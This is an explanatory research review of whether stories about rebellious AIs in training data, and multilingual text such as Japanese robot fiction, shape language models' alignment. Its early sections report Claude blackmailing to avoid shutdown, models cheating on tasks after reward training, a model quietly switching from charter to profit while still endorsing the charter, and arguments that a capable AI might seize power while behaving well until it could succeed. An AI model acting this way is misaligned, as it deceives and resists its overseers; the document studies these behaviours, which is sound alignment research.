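The experiments don't establish that science fiction caused the blackmail, because none of them removed it from Claude's training data. Good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, and a model could also have picked up the idea from thrillers about people. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and an affair discovered just before a shutdown would suggest blackmail to most readers even if the main character were human. The effect of the name fits this explanation, since a character with an unfamiliar name may seem more fictional.

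Nobody appears to have pretrained a model on data that lacks only stories about rebellious machines. Tice and colleagues came closest with their filtered model, but their blocklist removed technical articles, news and safety research along with the fiction.

The success of Anthropic's stories also seems to conflict with the poor results from *Huckleberry Finn* and its AI companion. One possible reason is that Anthropic's models were better at applying a story's lesson to an unfamiliar situation. Another is that Anthropic's stories explained the AI's decisions and worked best when combined with direct descriptions of Claude's character.

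### Simple tests and larger models

Tice and colleagues test a model by having it read a short dilemma and pick one of two options, which is much simpler than running a company's email. They acknowledge this and say that their models are too weak for realistic tasks. A commenter on their draft suspected that much of the benefit came from the similarity between the questions and the synthetic documents. The drop from 40 to 6 percent on the held-out questions shows that the model had not just memorized answers, but those questions have the same format and cover many of the same dangers.

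OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, but left out safety training so that it would not hide the documents' effect.

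On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. In tests closer to ordinary use, this order mostly disappeared. In all the chat tests, which included conversations that tend to elicit deception and a version of the blackmail scenario, both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the copy without any. The good documents helped more in the blackmail test, but the bad ones helped more in a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model carried out tasks, such as coding problems it could solve only by cheating, the three copies did about equally well on average.

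The OpenAI researchers suggest that training on documents about either bad or good AIs may make misalignment more noticeable to a model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently later. They inserted 340 million tokens of documents at only one stage, so using more documents or inserting them earlier might have had a more lasting effect. If documents about bad AIs can improve behaviour as much as documents about good ones, the proportion of rebellious AIs in a corpus does not reliably predict how the model will behave.

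*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) reports less encouraging results on how well such effects last. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about AI dispatchers in an invented shipping world. In some documents the dispatchers assign work to crews by a fair-minded charter, and in others they choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 sample decisions in which both approaches gave the same answer, so only the documents indicated which motive to follow.

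Under these conditions, when the two motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose profit 92 percent of the time after training on the profit documents. But when 164 of the sample decisions, or 2 percent, clearly favoured profit, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of conflicting examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

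The models followed charter rules only some of the time when those rules appeared in the documents but not in the sample decisions. The largest model followed them 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not seen the documents. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and the charter is an artificial set of rules about crews and cargo. They also copied published methods, and suspect that leading companies have better ones.

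### Stories or rewards

Some researchers think that training rewards affect a model's behaviour much more than the text it learns from. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, makes this case in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, published after critics complained that such scenarios could cause the behaviour they warn about. The group points out that Claude normally acts like the assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator, even though its training data contains plenty of stories about him. Claude's unintended habits, such as flattering users, look more like side effects of what training rewarded than like anything from science fiction.

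The group expects this to become more true as developers use more of their computing power to train models on hard problems by trial and error. Such training rewards success, so a model could learn to treat rules as obstacles even if its training data contained no fictional rebels. A commenter on the draft by Tice and colleagues argued that power is useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable AI would have a reason to seize it whatever stories it had learned from. Such an AI might also behave well until it had a real chance of succeeding, and no current test would show this.

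AI Futures Project also cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on fake articles about how Claude often cheats on tasks. The model then cheated more, but even simple post-training that addressed its behaviour greatly reduced the cheating. A story in the middle of a huge corpus would also presumably have less influence than a set of articles added at the end.

The results from Tice and colleagues count against part of this argument, because differences in the text about AI still affected their models after post-training. That post-training was simpler than what large companies use, however, and included none of the trial-and-error training that AI Futures Project has in mind. The results also offer some evidence that later training matters. OLMo 2, a more capable model of similar size that had not seen the synthetic documents, picked the misaligned action on 8 percent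 of the main questions when the prompt described it as helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on aligned documents scored 9 percent with the same prompt, so a model can evidently get a low score without those documents.

All four models also became broadly misaligned after the researchers trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The model that had learned from good examples was no more resistant than the others.

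To test whether rewards had caused Claude's blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues ran a smaller version of their alignment training on a smaller Claude model. Its misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, but it should have risen if the rewards had encouraged blackmail. They instead blame a gap in the alignment training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools.

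This is reasonable evidence about the alignment training, but weaker evidence about training for other skills. The longer runs used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so they could not show whether rewarding it for coding or solving problems makes it more ruthless. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that good stories would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns rewards.

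They also found a more efficient remedy than stories. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a person with an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour from 22 percent to about 1 percent, averaged over three kinds of test. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar attempt with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in which chat examples were also effective, including in situations unlike the ones in training. Fixing a problem with good chat examples or good stories does not show what caused it.

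Rewards and text can also jointly shape a model's behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a study in which Anthropic researchers let a model learn to cheat on its training tasks, after which it misbehaved in unrelated ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared if the model had first been trained on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. The rewards had taught the model to cheat, but the documents affected which character traits it associated with cheating.

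This suggests a way to reconcile most of the results. Post-training usually determines a model's behaviour where it gives clear examples, as in the shipping experiment. Where it gives no guidance or fits several motives equally well, the model relies more on what it learned from text. If so, rebellious characters affect behaviour mainly in situations that developers did not think to cover. Those situations should become rarer as post-training improves, though developers also keep giving models new kinds of work.

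### Why counting rebels may predict behaviour poorly

Multilingual data could change a model's behaviour by making rebels a smaller share of the AI characters it learns from, but the effect may be small. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI, of every kind, the finished model's share of misaligned choices on the main questions fell by only 10 percentage points. Switching from Llama 3.1's language mix to a Japanese model's would change the training data much less, since even in the invented example about half of the AI portrayals were still rebellious after the switch.

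Adding good examples had a much larger effect, so Japanese text might help more by adding examples of AI companions than by diluting examples of AI rebels. But the kind of companion seems to matter. Examples of an AI that considers deceiving its developers and decides against it worked best in the small models, and Doraemon is closer to Huck's AI friend than to that kind of AI.

*Story Imprinting* also indicates how much a character's resemblance to an assistant can matter. In one experiment, the stories contained helpful people with one odd habit and dismissive people with another. After training on these stories, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent. If AI characters work the same way, HAL, who is polite and competent until the crew plans to disconnect him, could influence a model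 more than the Terminator, even though a count of AI characters would weight them equally.

A small number of stories can also teach a model a specific reaction. In another of these experiments, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful person giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained assistant did the same in 16 percent of conversations with a rude user, and never with a polite one. The researchers trained finished models on a small, concentrated set of stories, so the numbers would probably be lower if the stories were scattered through a pretraining corpus. But a rare kind of scene could still affect how a model reacts to that situation, even if most of the AI characters in the corpus are friendly.

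The number of AI characters who rebel might predict a model's behaviour less well than what AI characters do when someone threatens to shut them down, gives them an order they disagree with, or leaves them unsupervised. Researchers who classify passages from different languages could record these scenes separately, along with whether the text explains the AI's decision. A language with many friendly robots might have very few such scenes, while English, which has a lot of writing about AI safety, might have the most examples of both good and bad behaviour.

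## Whether cultural content crosses languages and survives post-training

A Japanese story about a kind robot can affect a model's behaviour in English only if the model uses what it learned from Japanese text when it writes English. Anthropic asks, more generally, whether there is a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" or a single core that works across languages.

If a model stores concepts in a form shared across languages, Japanese stories can affect the AI character it plays in English, but the much larger number of English stories will outweigh them. If it stores concepts separately for each language, Japanese stories matter mainly when it works in Japanese. Suppose again that 60 percent of AI portrayals in English text and 30 percent in Japanese text are rebellious. If a model trained on Llama 3.1's language mix shared all its concepts across languages, 59 percent of the portrayals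 it drew on would be rebellious, whichever language it was using. If it shared none, the figure would be 60 percent in English and 30 percent in Japanese.

The proposal to add Japanese text would work poorly if a model shared either all of its cultural content across languages or none of it. If it shared everything, a developer would need an enormous amount of Japanese text to make a noticeable difference. If it shared nothing, no amount would change the assistant that English speakers use, and Japanese speakers would already have the friendlier one. In either case, post-training could still change the cultural content that the model learned in pretraining.

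### Shared concepts inside a model

A model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, and the model converts the last layer's list for the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer's list to see which next token gets the highest probability at that point.

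Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English. One of their prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave the French word "fleur", so the model had to produce the Chinese word for "flower". In the first half of the layers, no relevant word was likely. Around the middle, the English word "flower" became likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. This pattern appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

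Wendler and colleagues think that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't think the model translates everything into English and back. Their tests used single common words, so the results are weak evidence about anything as complicated as a character.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared language models' internal states for 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. A model's state for a sentence was more similar to its state for the translation than for an unrelated sentence, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of Llama 2, Llama 3, the Chinese-dominated model Baichuan 2, and BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages.

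However, the models differed in which language their middle layers were closest to. The Llama models' layers were closer to English even when processing Chinese, and Baichuan 2's were closer to Chinese even when processing English. BLOOM's showed no clear bias. Models therefore seem to share concepts between languages whatever they train on, but the training mix affects which language those concepts are closest to. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports a similar contrast for factual questions. English dominated the later middle layers of Llama 2, while a mixture of mainly European languages dominated those of BLOOM. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also finds that concepts are biased towards English, to a degree that varies between models.

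Wu and colleagues also tested whether similar internal states affect what a model writes or are only a by-product of training. At a middle layer of Llama 3, they subtracted the model's internal state for the word "Bad" from its state for "Good". They added the difference to the model's internal state as it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese openings. This made the continuations more positive about as effectively as using Spanish or Chinese words for "good" and "bad", and the text stayed fluent and relevant.

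This is better evidence for sharing across languages, because an attitude taken from English words changed text in other languages. But influence in that direction does not help the multilingual proposal. The researchers did not test whether an attitude taken from Spanish or Chinese words changes English text, which would be closer to testing whether Japanese stories can change an English-speaking assistant.

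Anthropic's researchers found that a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shares some concepts across languages. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced its "features", patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with a particular concept. Many of the same features were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in whichever language it was using. They had to make the new features six times as strong as normal, so the experiment is better evidence that the languages share features than of how much one language normally influences another.

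The researchers also compared the features active when a model read paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was largest in the middle layers, and larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. English still had an advantage. The shared features for "large" were often more strongly connected to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents.

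Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant comparison for Japanese in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*. They tested three models: Llama 2; an early version of LLM-jp, trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese; and Swallow, which is Llama 2 trained on another 100 billion tokens, 90 percent of them Japanese. They gave each model 166 words to translate, repeat or guess from a description.

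When the answer was in Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers used English, Swallow's used both languages, and LLM-jp's used mainly Japanese. LLM-jp's also used more Japanese than English for answers in Chinese, but more English for answers in French. Training on Japanese text can therefore change how a model handles other languages, but the effect may be strongest for languages that resemble Japanese, such as Chinese, which shares many written characters with it.

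Some newer work suggests that models keep languages more separate. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) finds that smaller models rely on a shared space close to English, while larger ones tend to work in a separate space for each language. This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that the larger model shared more across languages, but the two studies used different models and measures, so both could be right about the models they tested. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a recent finding that writing a language such as Hindi in Latin letters activates largely different features from writing it in its normal script.

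On balance, the evidence suggests that languages partly share concepts within a model, and that English has the most influence in models that learned mostly from English. But a shared concept of a robot may have different associations in different languages. A model could understand the English and Japanese words for "robot" in the same way and still connect the Japanese one more strongly to *Doraemon*.

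Zhong and colleagues found a hint of how this might work when they asked only a small set of questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the Japanese school year begins. The middle layers favoured answers that fit the culture of the language the model was using internally, and later layers shifted towards the culture of the language it was writing in. If AI characters work the same way, an English archetype could be active inside a model without appearing in its Japanese answer.

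### The countries that models choose

Another way to study cultural content is to ask questions whose answers differ by country and see which country the model chooses. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 such questions, such as what traditional dances exist or what values shape family life. They translated the questions into 24 languages and told eight models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. Another model then extracted the places from the answers, with 98 percent accuracy on a sample of 264.

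The models most often chose a country where the language of the question is official. The table gives the share of such answers, how often each model named Japan when the question was not in Japanese, and how often it named the United States when the question was not in English.

| Model | Country where the language is official | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
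| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

The high shares in the first column are evidence that models tie some cultural content to a language, so a question in Japanese usually gets an answer about Japan. Command R's share is low partly because no place could be extracted from 15 percent of its answers.

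Japan's prominence is harder to explain. When asked in English, the eight models named Japan about 27 percent of the time, almost as often as all the countries where English is an official language combined (31 percent). English text about culture describes the United States far more often than Japan, so the models were not simply choosing countries in proportion to how often the text describes them.

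The table exaggerates Japan's lead over the United States, however, because it counts the many English answers about Japan but leaves out English answers about the United States. Without the English and Japanese questions, the models named Japan 10,368 times and the United States 8,782 times. Each country led in 11 of the other 22 languages.

German has a slightly larger share of Common Crawl than Japanese does, but the models named Japan 13,261 times in languages other than Japanese and Germany 2,122 times in languages other than German. If cultural content followed language share, the two countries would have come up about equally often.

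One possible reason is that people write a lot about Japanese culture in other languages. If so, a developer who counted only Japanese-language text would underestimate how much a model already knows about Japan, including its fictional robots. The choice of questions also matters, since Japan comes up often in answers about traditions, food and the arts but drops to third or fourth place in politics and history. Naming Japan in an answer about dances does not mean that a model has absorbed Japanese attitudes, and the researchers did not count answers about AI or robots separately.

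Language share was much better at predicting how many different countries a model named. The Spearman rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and the number of countries in the answers was 0.84. In Assamese, which has very little text online, 83 percent of answers were about a country where the language is official, compared with 31 percent in English. More text in a language may therefore make a model's answers in that language less focused on the countries where it is official. A model that had seen little Japanese might rely on *Doraemon* more than one that had also seen thousands of Japanese reviews of Hollywood films.

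### How post-training changes the choice

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues then compared base models with their post-trained versions to see when the preference for a few countries appeared. They used normalized entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread. It is 1 if a model names all countries equally often and 0 if it always names the same one. Entropy fell after post-training in seven of eight pairs from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, for example from 0.81 to 0.63 in Mistral 7B. The exception was the smaller Gemma model, where it rose by 0.01.

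The researchers also tested OLMo models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. The largest change came during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. In the smaller OLMo 2 model, entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage and was 0.64 in the final version. In the larger one, it fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and then rose to 0.71.

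Post-training strengthened a preference that the base models already had. The base models often named the United States and Japan, but also India, China and several European countries. The finished models mostly named more countries in total, but a larger share of their answers were the United States and Japan. A relatively small set of sample answers can therefore change how often cultural content appears, even when the pretraining corpus stays the same.

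This comparison covered only English questions, so it does not show whether post-training also strengthened the tie between, say, Japanese questions and Japan. The comparison also weakens the case for judging a model's archetypes from its corpus. Tice and colleagues found that differences in text about AI still affected behaviour after post-training, but effects can survive in different proportions. After post-training, an assistant might favour a kind of AI character that was uncommon in the corpus if that character resembled the sample answers.

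Post-training had a different effect on factual questions. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on location, such as the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age or the date of the constitution. They collected answers for 49 countries and regions in 12 languages, then asked 32 models the questions without naming a place.

Some American answers are also correct elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too, so a model that gives this answer in Indonesian is not necessarily thinking of the United States. The researchers therefore calculated

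US bias = observed share of responses with the US answer − share expected from such coincidences.

Across the 11 non-English languages, the US answer appeared in an average of 50 percent of responses, compared with an expected 26 percent. The average bias was therefore 24 percentage points, with a range from about zero in Falcon 3 to 42 points in Grok 4.

The models' most common problem was adding an unnecessary US answer to a correct local one, which happened in 17.5 percent of responses. In another 6.5 percent, they gave the US answer instead of the local one. For example, when asked in French about "the constitution", a model gave the date of the American one.

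Finished models had a stronger US bias than their base models in every family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared. The increase correlated strongly (0.95) with the number of answers the models listed. Base models usually gave one local answer, while finished models listed several, usually including the United States. Some of the bias therefore comes from a tendency to give longer answers, which may not affect a persona at all.

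The US bias was also much weaker for questions about leisure and culture (7 percentage points) than for questions about government and infrastructure or language (23 to 30 points). This fits Japan's prominence in the answers that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues collected. Fictional robots are closer to leisure and culture than to government, so a strong American default for facts is poor evidence of an American default for AI characters.

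### Does a different language bring a different culture?

Bilingual people sometimes think or answer in a way that fits the culture of the language they are using. If models did this reliably, a Japanese prompt might bring out Japanese expectations about AI along with Japanese words. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with English and Chinese in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*.

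They gave eight tasks to two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the image generator DALL-E 3, and to two Chinese models from Baidu, ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG-1.0. The tasks came from psychological studies in which East Asians and North Americans had answered differently. Each task ran 100 times for every combination of developer and prompt language, to separate the developer's influence from the language's.

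Prompt language sometimes had the effect seen in people. In a task about an employee who keeps arriving late, the models gave collective causes slightly more weight when prompted in Chinese (an average rating of 3.05 out of 7) than in English (2.93). In other tasks the effect was reversed. Japanese people usually mention more background details than Americans when they describe a scene, but the models mentioned more objects when prompted in English than in Chinese.

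On a task about grouping words, prompt language had a large effect on both models, but the effects were in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. Given "seagull", "sky" and "dog", East Asians are more likely to pair the seagull with the sky, because the two go together, while Americans are more likely to pair the two animals. The average score for the East Asian style was almost the same in both prompt languages, 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. But ERNIE's score fell from 6.78 in English to 5.30 in Chinese, which implies that GPT-4o's rose from about 7.3 to 8.9. The American model therefore changed in the same direction as people do, unlike the Chinese one.

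The developer's country did not predict cultural style any better. DALL-E 3 drew landscapes with more objects than iRAG-1.0 did, although East Asians usually draw more objects than North Americans. Hu and colleagues conclude that neither the prompt language nor the country of origin produces a stable cultural style. It is therefore risky to assume that a model will adopt a Japanese view of AI when it writes in Japanese, or that a Chinese model will have a Chinese one.

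The researchers attribute some of these results to post-training that rewards the answers people prefer. When they asked ERNIE in English how often it would ideally like to feel calm and similar emotions, it gave the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. They suggest that an always positive assistant persona hides cultural differences learned before post-training. This is plausible, but they did not test any base models. They also tested only one company's models from each country, so they can't distinguish national differences from differences between OpenAI and Baidu.

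### Stories that models write

Stories are closer to AI archetypes, because a model has to invent characters and decide what they do. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The prompts were all in English and differed only in the nationality, as in a request for a "potential Norwegian story".

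Almost all of the 11,800 stories had the same plot, with scenery from the country in the prompt. Someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community is losing touch with its traditions, and solves the problem by organizing an event. In a Norwegian story, forest spirits might warn the heroine that nature is out of balance. In one from Ghana, young people have forgotten the old dances because of their smartphones, and the heroine organizes a festival.

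If the model treats AI characters in the same way, asking for a Japanese robot story would change the setting but not how the robot behaves. The stories also shared a plot that avoided serious conflict and toned down real-world disputes. A finished assistant with this habit might write few hostile machines in any language, whatever its training text contained, so its stories may not show whether that text included rebellious ones.

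In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) also varied the language of the prompts. They had four models write about 13,000 short stories based on 414 proverbs in 15 languages. Some prompts used a proverb in its original language and others used a translation. The researchers then measured how similar the stories were in meaning, using a program that represents each text as a list of numbers.

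The moral usually stayed the same, but the characters and events often changed. For the English proverb "Ignorance is bliss", one story was about an AI entrepreneur who discovers hidden risks in a system already in use. The version based on a translation was about a traditional artist who learns new techniques. For "More haste, less speed", a story about someone who rushes to a job interview and fails became one about a café worker who succeeds by staying calm.

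In a set of 500 pairs of similar stories, 96 percent differed in who acted and who was acted upon, and 69 percent differed in who had power. The researchers selected the pairs partly for such changes, so these figures are not typical. But the examples show that a model can keep a story's general lesson while replacing all of its characters. A lesson such as "be careful what you build" could therefore cross from English to Japanese without HAL or the Terminator.

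Stories by different models were also very similar, scoring from 0.78 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. In some cases, stories by two companies' models were more alike than stories one model wrote from the original and translated versions of a proverb. Some similarity is unavoidable when models write about the same proverb, and the main experiment also used a fixed template. Changing the language made a bigger difference when the models could write more freely.

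Neither of these studies looked at how AI characters behave. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) looked at stories about artificial people, but only in English. In 2019, 250 Americans continued short openings in which a human creates an artificial human and someone falls in love with it. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continued the same openings 80 times.

The human writers and the models both produced variations on the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who falls in love with his statue. Only the human stories had themes of loneliness, grief, or violence towards people or artificial humans. The models were presumably trained on many violent robot stories, so a finished model's fiction is not a reliable sample of the fiction in its training data. However, the human sample was larger, which gave rare themes more chances to appear, and the request for a love story may have steered the models away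 from writing about rebels.

### A direct test

Beguš's method could be adapted to test whether AI archetypes cross languages. Researchers would give models story openings in several languages that place an AI in neutral situations, such as learning that its owner plans to replace it. Native speakers should write or check the openings, because a word that sounds neutral in English might suggest a toy or a weapon in Japanese. Half of the prompts could ask for a story, and the other half could tell the model that it is an AI and ask what it would do.

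The prompts should vary language and country separately. An English prompt could ask for a story set in Japan, a Japanese prompt could ask for one set in the United States, and other prompts could name no country. If Japanese settings produced more companions in both languages, the model would have learned something about Japan that it could use in either language. If companions became more common only when the prompt was in Japanese, it would be more likely that the model stores what it learned separately for each language.

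Researchers should test base models as well as the assistants trained from them. If a difference between languages appears in the base model but not in the assistant, post-training has removed or hidden it. If there is no difference even in the base model, adding more text in one of the languages is unlikely to help much.

Readers would then classify the AIs as in a corpus count, working from translations into a single language so they could not guess the original. To detect a ten-point difference in the share of AIs that rebel, the researchers would again need about 360 stories per language. Stories from the same prompt tend to be alike, so the stories should come from many different openings.

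Comparing the languages of a single model still doesn't show that Japanese text can affect English behaviour. Swallow is Llama 2 with a lot of extra Japanese training, so comparing the two base models would be a rough test. Researchers could ask both for English stories about AIs and see whether the AI characters in Swallow's stories are friendlier. They would also need a third model, Llama 2 with the same amount of extra English training, since any further training might change the stories.

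With the rates of rebels assumed above, and if AI portrayals are equally common in both languages, Swallow's additional training would lower the rebellious share of all the AI portrayals it had seen by only about 1.4 percentage points. Detecting a change that small would take more than 18,000 stories from each model. A larger difference would suggest that text from late in training has more influence, as Tice and colleagues found when they added their documents at different stages.

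A friendlier story would still not prove that the model behaves better as an assistant. To test this, researchers could translate the dilemmas that Tice and colleagues used and give them to the same models in each language. A model that understands Japanese poorly would choose almost at random, so its score could differ from its English score without any influence from Japanese culture. The researchers would therefore also need to ask ordinary comprehension questions about the same situations.

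## Ways to change which AI characters a model learns from

A developer who wants a model to learn from fewer AI rebels and more AI companions can change the training text in several ways. The simplest is to add text in other languages and hope that it contains friendlier AI characters. The developer could also select AI fiction in those languages and repeat it, translate it into English, or have a language model write new stories. The first method requires far more text than the others, mainly because most text in any language has nothing to do with AI.

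### More text in other languages

Besides estimating the language mixes of open models, Takase and Honda studied the effect of training on more Japanese text. They gave several models three sets of questions about Japanese culture and general knowledge of Japan. They then compared the scores with the computing power each developer had used to train on Japanese text, measured as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of Japanese tokens. Scores rose with the logarithm of this computing power, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points.

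They were especially interested in continual pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished model further, here mostly on Japanese. The table gives the average of the three scores for each model. Where a model has two token counts, the first is the estimate for the original model and the second is the number the Japanese developers added.

| Model | Parameters | Japanese tokens | Average score |
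|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 274 billion | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow | 8 billion | 274 + 210 billion | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 (two versions) | 32 billion | 144 billion | 54 and 56 |
| Qwen 2.5 Bakeneko | 32 billion | 144 + 18 billion | 56 |
| ELYZA Shortcut (from Qwen 2.5) | 32 billion | 144 + 20 billion | 62 |
| ABEJA (from Qwen 2.5) | 32 billion | 144 + 70 billion | 68 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 | 13 billion | 911 billion | 67 |
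| Sarashina 2.2 | 3 billion | 2,339 billion | 67 |

Takase and Honda found that when they counted only the compute spent on Japanese, models adapted through continual pretraining followed about the same trend as models trained from scratch. Continual pretraining looks efficient when all of a model's compute is counted, because a little extra training raises the score a lot. They conclude that starting from a model that already knows English well does not reduce the Japanese compute needed to learn cultural knowledge.

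The trend is loose and accounts for a little over half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.57). By the researchers' measure, LLM-jp-3.1 used about three times as much Japanese compute as Swallow but scored slightly lower. Bakeneko and ELYZA added almost the same amount of Japanese text, but only ELYZA improved. The choice of text and the later training evidently matter too, so a well-chosen Japanese corpus might improve scores with less compute than the trend suggests.

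On mathematics and general-knowledge questions translated into Japanese, scores instead rose with the total compute across all languages. A company that wants its model to do well on such tests therefore has little reason to buy or prepare more Japanese text. It might do so to give the model friendlier AI characters to learn from, but these results are weak evidence that this would work, because a model can correctly answer questions about *Doraemon* without becoming more like him.

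Adding text about a culture can also have unpredictable effects. In *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained 160 versions of three finished models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets, which ranged from exam questions and news to social media posts and out-of-copyright Japanese literature. They then tested the models' knowledge of each culture and its values and norms, to see whether measurable properties of a dataset, such as the variety of its vocabulary, could predict the results.

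Selecting examples by their properties helped to some extent, but the useful properties differed between models. In a controlled test with Arabic, researchers chose sets of about 2,000 examples that were high or low in a particular property and compared the results with those from a random selection. Examples dense in meaning, such as exam questions, helped a Llama model slightly but made a Mistral model clearly worse. A DeepSeek model did worse with either the densest or the least dense examples than with random ones. Varied vocabulary helped most reliably.

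These fine-tuning datasets were small, with at most 30,000 examples each, so the results may not apply to a pretraining corpus. But the results are a reason to doubt that a given amount of Japanese text would have the same cultural effect on every model. A developer would have to test the effect on their own model.

### Choosing AI fiction and translating it

A developer could find Japanese stories about robots and repeat them until they made up more of the corpus. Upsampling only the AI fiction would avoid training on billions of tokens about unrelated subjects, such as recipes and train timetables. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that repeating text up to about four times was nearly as useful as adding new text, though they measured general language skill rather than the influence of characters.

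There may not be much fiction to repeat. Experts chose 115 fictional AIs for Osawa and colleagues, and 55 of those AIs were from Japan. If each of those 55 came from a separate novel of 150,000 tokens, the novels would contain about 8 million tokens. A thousand such novels would contain 150 million tokens, much of it about people.

The developer also has to decide whether to include every AI story or only those with friendly AI characters. Including every story works only if AI characters in Japanese fiction are friendlier on average, which nobody has established. If the developer includes only stories with friendly characters, the language matters much less, since they could also choose such stories in English. Nobody appears to have tested either approach with non-English stories.

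Translating the stories into English would avoid the question of whether a model uses in English what it learned from Japanese. The work is manageable, since a thousand novels would be a tiny addition to Hugging Face's FineTranslations, which already contains more than a trillion tokens of originals and English translations, according to InfoQ.

*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) describes small models trained on English translations from this dataset. One drawback it mentions is that translations keep the original documents' content, so they lack the references and cultural knowledge of text by English speakers. This is an advantage for a developer who wants Japanese robots in English text. However, the models learned from at most a gigabyte of text, and the paper does not study AI characters.

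Most research on translated training data concerns translation out of English. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a trillion-token corpus translated into 36 languages, summarizes earlier studies. Models trained on machine-translated Basque or Indian-language text were competitive with models trained on native text in standard language tests, but studies of Arabic, Indonesian and Tamil found linguistic or cultural gaps. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reports that models trained on machine-translated text did worse at tasks that require cultural nuance, such as recognizing toxic language. Further training on a limited amount of native text usually improved their grammar and performance on other tasks.

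Nuance lost in translation could matter for AI characters. Doraemon calls himself *boku*, a word for "I" that boys and men use in informal speech. English has no equivalent, so a translation might keep everything he does but make him sound less like a friend. Human translators could fix this in a few hundred novels, but not in a trillion tokens of text.

### Copyright

Most of the relevant fiction is still under copyright. In Japan, protection lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Osamu Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, died in 1989, so his works are protected until the end of 2059. Hiroshi Fujimoto, who drew *Doraemon*, died in 1996, so his are protected until the end of 2066. Aozora Bunko, a free online library of Japanese literature, mostly contains works by authors who died before 1968, when stories about robot companions were still fairly new. The free classics from Europe include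 *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, in which the artificial beings turn on people.

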